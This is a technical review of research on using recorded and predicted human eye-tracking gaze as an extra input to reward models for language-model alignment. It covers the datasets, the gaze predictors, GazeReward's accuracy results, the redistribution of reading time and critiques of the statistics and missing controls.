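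Some of the correlation may come from word length rather than meaning. The researchers added up attention over all the tokens in a word, so a long word made of four tokens tends to receive more than a short word made of one, and people also look longer at long words. In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so words near the beginning can receive attention from many more places than words near the end. This may partly explain why BERT-type models matched readers better. For each model, the researchers also reported the layer with the highest correlation, which makes the match look better than it would in a layer chosen beforehand.

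To test whether gaze adds anything for alignment, a study would have to control for word length and position, then check whether the remaining gaze differences predict people's choices. High correlation alone could be a reason not to use gaze, because it might mean that the model already has the same information.

### What EMTeC adds

The *EMTeC* recordings are more precise and include more readers per text. The researchers recruited 119 native English speakers and kept data from 107. The texts came from three models released in 2023: Phi-2, Mistral 7B Instruct and WizardLM 13B. Each model wrote stories, poems, arguments, summaries, news articles and other short texts.

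The researchers also varied the decoding method. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while beam search compares several possible continuations. The other three methods pick a token at random from all tokens, from the 50 most probable, or from the smallest group whose combined probability passes a threshold. Beam search was not available for Phi-2, which left 14 combinations of model and method.

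The 42 prompts yielded 588 texts. Each participant read one version for every prompt, so nearly eight people on average read each text, compared with at most three in OASST-ETC. After each text, participants answered a comprehension question and rated how difficult and how engaging the text was. They did not know that language models had written the texts.

The choice of model and decoding method made almost no difference to reading. Excluding skipped words, average total reading time was between 325 and 328 milliseconds per word for all three models, and between 323 and 331 for all five methods. The type of text mattered much more:

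| Type of text | Total reading time per fixated word | Words reread |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 273 ms | 17% |
| Non-fiction | 310 ms | 19% |
| Poetry | 404 ms | 33% |

A reward based on raw reading time would therefore mostly reflect whether a text is a poem or a story. Researchers would have to compare texts of the same type, or ideally responses to the same prompt, to learn anything about quality.

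*EMTeC* also includes the probability the model assigned to each token as it generated the text. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how predictable each word was under that model, then examine the reading time that predictability, length and frequency leave unexplained. OASST-ETC does not allow this analysis. However, researchers cannot use *EMTeC* to link the unexplained time to a preference, because its readers did not choose between two texts. Its engagement rating comes closest to a judgement, but it does not measure whether a response is correct.

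The researchers avoided models with extensive RLHF training and removed any prompt for which a model mentioned being an AI or repeated the question. The texts therefore read more like ordinary prose and less like the answers people now get from an assistant.

### Connecting reading to the reader's own choice

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded reading and choice from the same people. They used mouse movement instead of an eye tracker: the text was blurred, and readers uncovered it by moving the cursor over it. Three hundred crowdworkers each judged ten pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so that three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

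These readers skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. They mostly skipped words near the end, which suggests that many had made up their minds before finishing. They went back to the chosen response in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision.

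Pairs of annotators who chose different responses read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than pairs who agreed (315). Like the gaps in OASST-ETC, this difference fits the idea that time per word measures difficulty more than approval.

The annotators matched the original HH-RLHF labels 59% of the time, almost the same as in OASST-ETC. Agreement among the annotators was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). If both answers are equally common, two annotators agree about 62% of the time. de Langis and colleagues consider this normal for such a subjective task, but it is a problem for anyone who adds new gaze recordings to an existing preference dataset. The new reader would have chosen the other response in about four pairs in ten, so their gaze might show what they liked about the response labeled as rejected.

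### Readers, texts and hours of recording

| | OASST-ETC | *EMTeC* | de Langis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 24 | 107 | 300 |
| Texts | 652 | 588 | 2,000 |
| Average words per text | 58 | 87 | 136 |
| Readers per text | 1 to 3 | About 8 | 3 |
| Measurement | Eye tracker, 60 Hz | Eye tracker, 2,000 Hz | Mouse |
| Choice between texts | Yes | No | Yes |

OASST-ETC is the only one of the three that records both readers' eye movements and their choices between responses, and it is small. Its readers are highly educated, so they probably find dense answers easier than most users do. They could also avoid subjects they did not know, which is sensible for collecting good judgements but excludes cases in which a reader struggles with an unfamiliar topic. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that few people read each text and that pairs ranked closer together might show weaker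 effects.

The texts in both eye-tracking datasets also had to fit on one screen. Many assistant responses are several hundred words long, with headings, lists or code, and people scroll through them. De Langis and colleagues found that readers skipped text towards the end of responses. This skipping may be much more common in long answers, where a word could have no reading time because the reader never reached it.

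Newer collections supplement OASST-ETC. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) used an eye tracker to record native and non-native speakers as they read model-written stories, and also collected their ratings. Chang and colleagues collected webcam gaze and mouse movement from people reading and judging model responses. General reading datasets have grown much faster. Jakobi and colleagues report that an early dataset from 2003 had 20 readers, while MECO, a recent multilingual collection, has more than 1,000. However, these datasets mostly record ordinary reading.

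The time needed to record 1,000 preference pairs can be roughly estimated from published designs. An *EMTeC* session took about an hour for 42 texts, including calibration, questions and breaks. At that pace, recording the 2,000 responses would take about 48 hours with one reader per pair, or 143 hours with three. OASST-ETC gives a lower limit. Its readers made about 0.78 fixations per word, at 340 milliseconds each, or about 31 seconds for a pair of responses. At that rate, recording would take 8.5 hours with one reader per pair, or 26 hours with three, excluding time for prompts, ratings and calibration.

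Paying readers also costs more in the laboratory than on the web. *EMTeC* participants received 30 Swiss francs a session, so 1,000 pairs with three readers each would cost roughly 4,300 francs in payments alone. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for ten pairs. At that rate, the same number of judgements would cost $900.

At the pace of *EMTeC*, recording one reader for each of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF would take about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work on one eye tracker. Gaze predictors avoid this recording time, but when Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran one on the OASST-ETC responses, most of the differences in gaze between chosen and rejected responses were smaller than in the recordings.

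## Predicting gaze for text that nobody has read

Eye trackers can only measure reading times while someone reads the text, and preference datasets normally don't include these measurements. OASST-ETC has eye-tracking recordings for 326 pairs. For GazeReward, a reward model with gaze as an extra input, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used 8,143 pairs from OASST1 and 7,351 from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness. UltraFeedback, which Lee and colleagues also used, has about 64,000 pairs.

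RLHF makes the problem worse because the policy generates new responses throughout training. A small run with 10,000 prompts and four responses per prompt produces 40,000 texts. If these were as short as the OASST-ETC responses and people read them at the same pace, reading each one once would take about 170 hours. Training would also have to stop after every batch until the readers had finished.

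Most experiments therefore use synthetic gaze. In their review of cognitive signals, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues cover two alignment studies, both of which used it. They warn that gaze predictors add parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and may introduce bias, but the predictors are much smaller than language models and can stay unchanged while the language model trains.

### From text to reading times

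GazeReward used two predictors, one at a time. Both take the prompt and the response as plain text and output numbers for each token.

Xinting Huang and Nora Hollenstein published the smaller one in 2023. It has 17.5 million parameters and estimates only total reading time, in three steps:

1. An embedding layer from T5, a language model from Google, converts each token into a list of numbers.
2. A two-layer BiLSTM, a network that passes a running summary from token to token in both directions, adjusts each list to reflect the words before and after it.
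3. A small network with one hidden layer turns each adjusted list into an estimate of reading time.

The estimate is a group number rather than a duration in milliseconds. Average durations differ between corpora, so Huang and Hollenstein divided each duration by the average for its corpus. They then sorted the results into groups of nearly equal size and replaced each with the number of its group. This makes the corpora comparable, but a very long look ends up in the same top group as a moderately long one. On a randomly chosen, held-out quarter of the data, the mean squared error was 4.02, or a typical error of about two groups.

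The predictor and the reward model split words into tokens differently, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues add up the predicted values for each word and divide the total evenly among the reward model's tokens. In their example, the predictor splits "astrophotography" into three tokens with values of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. The total is 32.88, so each of the reward model's five tokens gets 6.58. However, Huang and Hollenstein had trained the predictor to give most tokens the value of the whole word, so adding up three of them counts the word about three times. The final numbers therefore depend partly on how many tokens a word has, and long or rare words usually have more.

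*TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (Li and Rudzicz, 2021) describes the larger predictor, which has 125 million parameters. The predictor was an entry in the competition for which Hollenstein and colleagues defined the five measures. It consists of RoBERTa and one linear layer, which estimates each measure as a weighted sum of the numbers RoBERTa outputs for a token. If a word has several tokens, the first gets the estimates and the others get zeros.

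RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and many conversations are longer, so GazeReward cuts them into windows of 512 tokens that overlap by 50. For a text of 900 tokens, the first window covers tokens 1 to 512 and the second covers tokens 463 to 900. Tokens 463 to 512 get two sets of estimates, which GazeReward combines with linear weights. The estimate for token 513 comes from the second window alone, with only 50 earlier tokens as context. If the response explained a term at token 100 and uses it again at token 513, the predictor cannot take the explanation into account.

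### Simulating where the eyes go next

Reading times for each word leave out the order in which people looked at the words. *Eyettention* (Deng, Reich and colleagues, 2023) predicts this order one fixation at a time. One part of the model encodes the sentence with BERT, and another encodes the fixations so far. An attention mechanism combines the two, using only words near the current fixation, much as a reader's perceptual span covers only nearby text.

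Suppose the simulated eyes are on "borrows" in "The sky borrows its blue from the sea." Eyettention assigns a probability to every possible jump, such as one word forward to "its" or one word back to "sky", and to stopping. The program draws one of these options according to the probabilities, adds the new fixation to the scanpath, and repeats until it draws a stop or reaches a maximum length. Another run gives a different scanpath, as another reader would.

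Eyettention predicts where fixations fall but not how long they last. Its training data include durations, but the program sets them all to zero during generation. A simulated scanpath can therefore show that a reader skipped "borrows" or went back to it, but not the total reading time.

To measure accuracy, Deng and colleagues counted how many fixations they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one scanpath into another, then divided by the length of the longer one. For English sentences and readers absent from the training data, the average distance between a simulated and a human scanpath was 0.568, compared with 0.542 between two people reading the same sentence and 0.781 for randomly placed fixations. Eyettention's scanpaths are nearly as close to a person's as another person's are, but people's scanpaths differ so much that this is not a demanding standard.

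Deng and colleagues trained the model on one set of English sentences and found that it was less accurate on another, for which gaze was recorded with different equipment. If their scores are in bits, as they appear to be, the typical probability the model assigned to a reader's actual next fixation fell from about 20% to 12%. The new sentences were also longer, so readers had more words to look at next. Further training on the new corpus raised the probability to 16%, and a few hundred examples provided most of the improvement. A modest number of recordings from people reading chatbot answers might therefore improve a predictor considerably.

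### What the predictors learned from

| Corpus | What people read | English predictor trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Newspaper articles | T5 and BiLSTM |
| GECO | A detective novel by Agatha Christie | T5 and BiLSTM |
| ZuCo 1 and 2 | Single sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia | T5 and BiLSTM; RoBERTa |
| Provo | Short passages from varied sources | RoBERTa |
| CELER | Single newspaper sentences | Eyettention |

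Unlike chatbot answers, the texts used to train gaze predictors have no bulleted lists, code or headings and do not answer a question from the reader. They are mostly published, edited writing with few misspellings or obviously false statements, so the predictors had little chance to learn how people react to the faults that annotators are supposed to notice. The readers were also not choosing between two texts.

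The corpora are also small. Li and Rudzicz trained on 800 ZuCo sentences, averaging about 20 words each, and roughly 2,600 words from Provo. The total is about 18,000 words, half as much text as OASST-ETC contains. CELER sentences average only 11 words. When GazeReward applies the RoBERTa predictor to a conversation of several hundred tokens, most of the tokens are in positions for which the predictor had no gaze data. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that both of their predictors were trained on small datasets that did not match the task.

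### How much comes from word length and frequency

Before using RoBERTa, Li and Rudzicz tried to predict gaze from four simple features of each word: its length, its frequency in English, whether it contained a capital letter, and whether it contained punctuation. None of these features describes the rest of the sentence. The table shows the mean absolute error, with each measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

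| Prediction method | Total reading time | All five measures |
|---|---|---|
| The median for every word | 2.73 | 7.17 |
| Four simple features, linear regression | 1.81 | 4.75 |
| Four simple features, support vector regression | 1.73 | 4.34 |
| RoBERTa | 1.57 | 3.93 |
| RoBERTa trained on Provo first | 1.56 | 3.89 |

Support vector regression, which can fit curved relationships, reduced the error for total reading time by 1.00 compared with the median. RoBERTa reduced it by 1.16. The four simple features therefore achieved about 86% of RoBERTa's improvement.

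*LAST at CMCL 2021 Shared Task* (Bestgen, 2021) won the competition with decision trees rather than a neural network. Their inputs were each word's length, position and frequency, how quickly people recognise it in isolation, and how strongly it is associated with the word before it. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the recorded measures, so they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. A version with only length and position had an error of 4.22, compared with 3.81 for the full system and 3.93 for the best entry from Li and Rudzicz. The full system's advantage came mainly from fixation proportion, and two other entries, including the one based on RoBERTa, were slightly better on total reading time.

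These results make it hard to attribute any benefit from synthetic gaze to human reading, because much of a predictor's output is an estimate of word length and rarity, which a reward model could get from a word list.

### Synthetic and recorded gaze on the same responses

For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the RoBERTa predictor on the responses their participants had read and tested whether the synthetic gaze also differed between chosen and rejected responses. The table shows these differences alongside those in the recorded gaze, again as rejected minus chosen, in standard deviations.

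| Measure per word | Recorded, all pairs | Synthetic, all pairs | Recorded, "unanimous" pairs | Synthetic, "unanimous" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The only statistically significant synthetic gaps are those in total reading time and first fixation duration across all pairs. The gap in first fixation duration is as large in synthetic gaze as in the recordings, and narrowly misses significance in the smaller group (p = 0.051). The gap in the number of fixations almost disappears in the synthetic gaze.

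Word length explains the synthetic gaps no better than the recorded ones, so the predictor's output must depend on something else in the text, perhaps rare or misspelt words. The predictor had no access to the OASST-ETC readers, so a gap in first fixation duration can arise without their reactions.

The gaps that weakened are harder to interpret. They might reflect reactions that no predictor could infer from the text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues instead suggest that this predictor had too little training data, and none from the task. Fitting a predictor to some of the OASST-ETC readers and testing it on the rest would help decide between these explanations. If the gaps remained weak even with plenty of suitable training data, that would favour the first.

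The comparison also uses averages over whole responses. Synthetic and recorded gaze could show the same average gap but differ in which words took longest, and a dense signal has to be accurate for individual words.

### Whether synthetic gaze adds information

The main objection to synthetic gaze is that it comes entirely from text that the reward model already receives. Let X be a prompt with two responses, Y the reader's choice and G the synthetic gaze. Since the predictor calculates G from X, G = f(X), and therefore

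$$P(Y \mid X, G) = P(Y \mid X).$$

Synthetic gaze could not improve a reward model that already predicted exactly how likely people were to choose each response given the text, but recorded gaze could, because it also depends on the reader. Ben and Carla read the same sentence, but Ben looked at "sea" for 490 milliseconds and Carla for 240. A gaze predictor would give the same number for both readers, so its output cannot explain why two annotators chose differently.

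A predictor can imitate individual readers if it has earlier recordings of them. Deng and colleagues gave Eyettention an identifier for each reader, which improved its score on new English sentences by about 4%. This adds information about a person's reading habits, but still none about their reaction to a particular response.

The reply to the objection is that a real reward model has to estimate P(Y | X). GazeReward had only 6,567 training pairs from OASST1, and their labels contain less than a kilobyte of information. The gaze predictor's parameters contain information from a separate source, the human eye-movement data its developers used, and synthetic gaze passes some of this information on to the reward model.

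A redundant number can still help a model make predictions. Body mass index, for example, is calculated from height and weight, so it adds no information to them. But if a disease depends on weight relative to height, a simple model with data on only 50 patients may predict the disease better from body mass index than from the two original measurements. Similarly, if people tend to reject responses that are hard to read, a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs could learn a single relationship between predicted reading time and preference instead of having to learn what makes text hard to read.

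This reply is plausible and consistent with the equation. If it is correct, the benefit of synthetic gaze should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows, because the reward model can then learn the useful features by itself. Training the reward model on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 pairs from one dataset, with and without synthetic gaze, would test this.

But the argument applies equally to any useful feature calculated from text, so it supports synthetic gaze in particular only if gaze works better than simpler features. GazeReward's reward models are also built on language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which have already learned a great deal about word frequency and predictability from their original training. A gaze predictor with 125 million parameters may add little.

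### Controls that could separate the explanations

Adding synthetic gaze also changes the reward model in ways unrelated to reading. GazeReward needs an extra network with 0.53 million parameters to convert the gaze values into a form the reward model can use. The values also act partly as noise, and *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that adding noise to a network's input during training can improve its performance on new data. Either change could explain an improvement over a model without gaze.

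A better test would keep the reward model and the extra network the same but replace the gaze values. For the example sentence, the inputs might look like this:

| Input | The | sky | borrows | its | blue | from | the | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 57 | 283 | 300 | 63 | 220 | 63 | 0 | 327 |
| Random numbers | 148 | 12 | 301 | 95 | 260 | 33 | 187 | 224 |
| Shuffled gaze | 220 | 63 | 327 | 57 | 0 | 283 | 300 | 63 |
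| Word length | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing the gaze values with random numbers keeps the additional parameters and the noise but removes any information about the text. If random numbers improve accuracy as much as gaze does, the improvement has nothing to do with reading.

**Shuffled gaze** keeps a response's gaze values but assigns them to the wrong words. The response's average stays the same, so a reward model could still use it to distinguish harder responses from easier ones. If shuffling doesn't reduce the benefit, the signal's density contributed nothing and one number per response would have been enough. Using gaze values from an unrelated response would also remove the response's own average.

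Comparing the gaze predictor with word length and frequency tests whether its extra computation provides any information beyond these two simple features. This is probably the most important comparison, because the two features already predict gaze well.

Using surprisal as a control tests whether the benefit comes from how predictable each word is. The strictest version would combine surprisal with word length and frequency.

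Another control would use a RoBERTa model of the same size, trained to predict something unrelated to eye movements. It would show whether the reward model benefits from gaze predictions specifically or from the output of any second language model.

*Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* used some of these controls in related work. It tested whether brain recordings help a model with language tasks, and compared them with random numbers and with five eye-tracking measures in the same architecture. This comparison separates the effect of the signal from the effect of having a second input.

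In the main comparisons for gaze-based reward models, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested GazeReward against the same reward model without gaze, and Lee and colleagues tested their version, which spreads reading times over neighbouring words, against the original GazeReward. The first comparison cannot separate the effect of gaze from that of word length, surprisal or added noise. In the second, both models use synthetic gaze, so it measures the effect of changing the gaze values, not of adding them.

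## Gaze as an input to the reward model

GazeReward gives a reward model the text of each response together with predicted reading times for its tokens. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It uses the same preference labels and loss as an ordinary reward model.

### Turning reading times into model input

A language model cannot use "300 milliseconds" directly. It first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and all its later layers work on these lists. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the open models behind GazeReward, an embedding has 4,096 numbers. GazeReward therefore has to turn gaze values into lists of the same length. It scores a response in five steps:

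1. It joins the prompt and the response, removes the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and runs a gaze predictor on the remaining text.
2. It keeps one, two or five gaze values per token. The single value is total reading time from the smaller predictor. The RoBERTa predictor supplies either total reading time and first fixation duration, or all five measures.
3. A small network called the projector converts each token's gaze values into 4,096 numbers.
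4. GazeReward joins these gaze embeddings to the text embeddings, and the language model processes the result.
5. A final layer outputs one score, where the original language model would have predicted the next token.

If f is the list of gaze values for a token, the projector calculates

$$e = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_1 f + b_1)\big) + b_2.$$

The first layer (W₁ and b₁) expands the gaze values to 128 numbers. LayerNorm shifts and rescales these to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the second layer expands the result to 4,096 numbers. During training, the projector sets a random 10% of the 128 numbers and 30% of the 4,096 to zero so that the reward model doesn't come to rely on any one of them.

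When total reading time is the only input, each of the 128 numbers is wx + b before rescaling, where x is the reading time and w and b start out random. If x is large, wx dominates, and rescaling removes most of the effect of its size. With the default starting values in PyTorch, which GazeReward uses, doubling x from 6.58 to 13.16 barely changes the rescaled numbers (the expected correlation between old and new is 0.997), while raising it from 0 to 6.58 changes them almost completely (0.15). So early in training, the projector is much better at distinguishing tokens with some reading time from tokens with none than at distinguishing long times from moderate ones. Training can correct this by adjusting w and b.

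### Concatenation and addition

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two ways of combining gaze with text. One of them, GazeConcat, places all the gaze embeddings before the text, between two trainable markers. For a text of eight tokens, the model might receive a start marker, eight gaze embeddings, an end marker and eight text embeddings, which makes 18 positions. The gaze embeddings contain no words, so they can be matched to words only by position. This is harder when the gaze predictor and the reward model split words differently, because the third gaze embedding may then belong to the second word instead of the third.

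GazeAdd adds the two embeddings for each token, number by number. With lists of three numbers instead of 4,096, the calculation for "borrows" could be

$$(0.2,\,-0.5,\,0.1) + (0.1,\,0.0,\,0.3) = (0.3,\,-0.5,\,0.4).$$

The input keeps its original length, and each gaze value stays attached to its word. The drawback is that the model receives only the sum and has to learn which part came from gaze.

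GazeAdd needs one gaze embedding per text token, so it must transfer the predicted values from the predictor's tokens to the reward model's. This transfer can go wrong with the RoBERTa predictor because a word's whole value goes to its first token. In the paper's example, the reward model's tokens for "astrophotography" begin with a line break. The line break gets the entire reading time of 24.53, and the four tokens that spell the word get zero. The token-matching software did not yet support Mistral 7B, so the paper reports only GazeConcat results for that model.

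Training uses the ordinary pairwise loss, with the gaze values g as an additional input for each response:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, g_w) - r(x, y_l, g_l)\big).$$

The reward model learns from the labels whether a long look is good or bad, which is a reasonable way to handle the ambiguity of gaze. If rejected responses tend to have long first fixations, training can lower the score of responses with them. The gaze predictor stays fixed during training. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained the projector and scoring layer in full, but adjusted the language model mostly through small added matrices, which takes less computation than changing all its parameters. Each run took 20 to 50 hours on one graphics processor.

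### Accuracy with and without gaze

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. They used 6,567 training pairs and 416 test pairs from OASST1, and 5,938 training pairs and 364 test pairs from HelpSteer2. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

They also tested the models trained on OASST1 on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Llama models have six gaze variants each, and Mistral has three.

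| Test data | Base model | Text only | Average gaze variant | Best gaze variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B | 65.5 | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| OASST1 | Mistral-7B | 66.3 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.7 | 60.4 | 62.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
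| RewardBench | Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 56.3 | 58.5 |
| RewardBench | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.9 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| RewardBench | Mistral-7B | 41.2 | 60.2 | 60.5 |

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe these gains in relative terms, as over 10% across datasets and over 40% for Mistral on RewardBench. In percentage points, the largest gains are 6.0 on OASST1, 9.1 on HelpSteer2 and 19.3 on RewardBench.

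The best evidence for this gaze approach is its consistency. On OASST1 and HelpSteer2, all 30 combinations of base model, gaze values and joining method beat the corresponding model without gaze. These results are not independent, however, because they share six baselines and two small test sets. A single baseline that scored low by chance would make up to six gaze variants look good.

Choosing the best variant by its test score also exaggerates the benefit, since the top score is usually partly due to luck. For Llama-3-8B, the average variant gained 4.3 points on OASST1 and 6.3 on HelpSteer2, about 70% of the best variant's gain.

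The results do not establish which gaze measures help. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues conclude that total reading time and first fixation duration contribute most, and that adding the other three measures improved performance in only one case. But in their published results, using all five measures beat using only those two in six of the ten comparisons on OASST1 and HelpSteer2. All ten differences are smaller than three points.

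The RewardBench gain is the largest and the hardest to attribute to gaze. If every pair counts equally, random guessing on 2,985 pairs would rarely score more than two points from 50%. Mistral scored 41.2% without gaze, so it systematically favoured the worse response. Reversing all its choices would have raised its accuracy to 58.8%, only 1.7 points below the best version with gaze.

A likely cause is a mismatch between the two datasets. OASST1 tends to favour long, cooperative answers, while many of RewardBench's safety prompts call for a refusal. Any signal that made the model rely less on length or cooperation could have raised its score, even if the signal carried no information about reading. The researchers also report no variation between runs for RewardBench.

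### How much a few hundred pairs can show

The test pairs are a sample, and another sample would have produced a different accuracy. For a true accuracy p and n pairs, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 2.2 points for an accuracy of 70% on 416 pairs and 2.6 points for 60% on 364 pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for an accuracy of 71.5% on OASST1 runs from about 67% to 76%.

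Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both models get right or wrong cannot favour either. If d is the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right and Δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not report d. If it is 20%, the 6-point gain on OASST1 has a standard error of 2.2 points and is probably real. If it is 40%, the standard error is 3.1 points and the gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness from training but does not add test pairs.

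The researchers mark 15 of the 30 gains on the two datasets as statistically significant. These include the best HelpSteer2 result, 62.4%, but not the best OASST1 result, 71.5%, because the baseline's accuracy varied by 2.1 points between runs.

The HelpSteer2 baseline is so weak that it is hard to learn much from beating it. Its accuracy of 53.3% on 364 pairs is only 1.3 standard errors above guessing, so the model without gaze may have learned almost nothing about which responses people preferred. HelpSteer2 pairs are difficult because the dataset normally has only two responses per prompt, and the chosen one may have been rated only slightly more helpful. For OASST1, the researchers could pick the two most different responses from a longer list.

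Adding the gaze input probably improved these reward models, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Without a control such as random numbers or word lengths, it is unclear whether the improvement came from the reading times, which were predicted from the same text.

### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

GazeReward credits all the time a reader spends looking at a word to that word, even though the reader also takes in part of the next one. To correct this, Lee and colleagues at KAIST added a step between the predictor and the projector to redistribute each token's total reading time over the surrounding tokens. They used only the smaller predictor and left the loss and the rest of GazeReward unchanged.

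The redistribution follows a bell-shaped curve that can be wider on one side than on the other. If the reader looks at token j, the raw weight for token i is

$$k_{j\to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases}\sigma_{\text{left}} & i<j,\\ \sigma_{\text{right}} & i\ge j.\end{cases}$$

The weight is 1 for the token itself and falls with distance. Dividing by the sum of the weights ensures that redistribution neither creates nor loses reading time:

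$$\hat{k}_{j\to i} = \frac{k_{j\to i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{S} k_{j\to m}}.$$

Here S is the number of tokens. The new value for token i is the sum of the shares it gets from all tokens, itself included:

$$g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{S} \mathrm{TRT}_j\,\hat{k}_{j\to i}.$$

In this example, the three words "sky borrows its" have average reading times of 283, 300 and 63 milliseconds, and each word counts as one token. With σ_left = 1 and σ_right = 2, a neighbour one place to the left gets a raw weight of exp(−1/2) = 0.607, and one two places to the left gets exp(−2) = 0.135. The weights for neighbours one and two places to the right are exp(−1/8) = 0.882 and exp(−1/2) = 0.607.

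For "sky", the raw weights are 1 for itself, 0.882 for "borrows" and 0.607 for "its", which add up to 2.489. "Sky" therefore keeps 283 × 1/2.489 = 114 milliseconds, passes 100 to "borrows" and passes 69 to "its". The other two words follow the same procedure:

| Time from | To "sky" | To "borrows" | To "its" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 114 | 100 | 69 | 283 |
| borrows | 73 | 121 | 106 | 300 |
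| its | 5 | 22 | 36 | 63 |
| New value | 192 | 243 | 211 | 646 |

The total is still 646 milliseconds, but the time for "its" has risen from 63 to 211. This makes some sense, because readers who skipped "its" probably saw it while looking at "borrows". The method also flattens the signal, reducing the ratio of the longest time to the shortest from almost 5 to 1.3.

Lee and colleagues train the two widths together with the reward model, starting both at 1 and using a learning rate 1,000 times higher than for the other parameters. Distances are in tokens rather than letters, so a long word split into four tokens takes up four positions.

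### What redistribution adds

The table shows the average accuracy over six seeds, the standard deviation between seeds, and the average widths after training. "Original gaze" means GazeReward without redistribution.

| Dataset and method | Base model | Original gaze | Redistributed gaze | σ_left | σ_right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, GazeConcat | Llama-3-8B | 69.23 ± 4.92 | 74.81 ± 1.32 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
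| OASST1, GazeConcat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.38 ± 3.88 | 74.73 ± 1.55 | 1.62 | 2.25 |
| OASST1, GazeAdd | Llama-3-8B | 69.27 ± 0.81 | 71.17 ± 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| OASST1, GazeAdd | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.30 ± 1.25 | 71.89 ± 1.22 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| HelpSteer2, GazeConcat | Llama-3-8B | 59.48 ± 3.66 | 62.64 ± 1.68 | 3.18 | 1.85 |
| UltraFeedback, GazeConcat | Llama-3-8B | 65.65 ± 2.12 | 74.20 ± 0.46 | 1.48 | 3.79 |

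Accuracy rose in all six settings. Lee and colleagues don't report results for a text-only model or one with random numbers in place of gaze, so the gains are only relative to GazeReward.

The original gaze models also varied widely between seeds. With Llama-3-8B and GazeConcat, they averaged 69.23% on OASST1, nearly the same as the 69.3% that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found with the same gaze value. But the standard deviation was 4.92 points, compared with a reported variation of 0.6 over the earlier three seeds. Three seeds may have been too few to reveal the instability. The earlier gain over text alone, from 65.5% to 69.3%, is smaller than the standard deviation across the new runs.

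A few failed runs could account for part of the gain. For example, five runs at 71.2% and one at 59.2% would produce almost the same average and standard deviation as the original gaze model's. Redistribution would then improve on a typical successful run by 3.6 points, and the other two points would come from avoiding the failure. Lee and colleagues do not publish results for individual runs, but they suggest that redistribution stabilises training by reducing the influence of single noisy predictions. The smaller gains with GazeAdd, where the original models were already stable, fit this explanation.

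To find out which part of the method mattered, they compared several ways of redistributing the time, using Llama-3-8B and GazeConcat on OASST1:

| Redistribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.23 ± 4.92 |
| Equal shares over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.18 ± 1.15 |
| Bell curve with a fixed left-to-right ratio of 1:4 | 71.46 ± 2.28 |
| Bell curve with one learned width for both sides | 74.19 ± 1.86 |
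| Bell curve with separately learned left and right widths | 74.81 ± 1.32 |

The symmetric curve achieved 4.96 of the 5.58 points, or 89% of the gain. The remaining 0.62 points are well within the variation between seeds. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from smoothing with a learned width, and little or none from the rightward lean that motivated the method. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry cannot account for the overall gain.

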